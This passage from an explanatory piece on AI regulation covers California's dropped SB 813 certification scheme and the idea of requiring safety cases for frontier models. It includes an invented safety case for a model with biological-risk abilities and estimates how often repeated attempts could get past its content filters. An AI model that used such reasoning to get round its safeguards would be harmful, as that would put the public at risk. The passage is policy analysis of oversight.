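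SB 813 originally proposed a similar design. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, provided they had plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. This presumption would have rewarded developers for joining, whereas Clark and Hadfield would require them to join. It would also have made a lenient certificate valuable. Legislators later removed both the certification scheme and the presumption.

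### Making the developer argue that its model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require one before a developer deploys a new frontier model. A framework describes how the developer will handle its models in general, while a safety case has to defend the release of a particular one. For the model that scored 55% on the virology exam, the outline might look like this (the case is invented):

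> Releasing this model will not materially increase the risk of a biological attack. We know what the model can do, because an independent team repeated our exam and got a score within 3 points of ours. Our filters work, and they stopped all 300 dangerous requests in a secret government set. Persistent attackers lose access because we block an account after five suspicious requests. Attackers also cannot avoid the filters by stealing the model, since an outside team failed to reach the weights in 40 hours.

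The regulator would look for the weakest step. Even if the 300 successes show that the filters stop 99% of such requests, someone who makes five independent attempts has about a 5% chance of getting an answer, and could then open another account. The developer would have to show that one answer is not enough to help an attacker, or improve its controls. The regulator would also have to consider the four steps together. If it is 95% confident in each, and its doubts about them are independent, its confidence that all four hold is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

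Safety cases would also discourage weak testing. Under SB 53, a developer can honestly report a score of 38% from plain prompts and do no further testing. In a safety case, that score would not support a claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities, because a better test might give a higher one. The developer would need to run the better test to support its claim. Britain's offshore rules place a similar burden on oil companies, though the record of platform disasters is too short to show how much those rules achieved.

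On the grid, the duty to prepare a safety case is management-based, since the developer chooses the argument and the tests. The duty becomes much stricter if a regulator must accept the case before release. The regulator would then be enforcing something close to a general duty, with the burden of proof on the developer. The EU's Code of Practice is less strict, because signatories can release a model before the AI Office has judged their reasoning.

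A law that required safety cases would still have to define "safe enough" or let the regulator decide. Officials would also need enough expertise to challenge an argument written by the people who know the model best and want to sell it. They could commission their own tests or hire a team to look for flaws in the case, but METR's investigation suggests such work can be expensive even when the developer cooperates.
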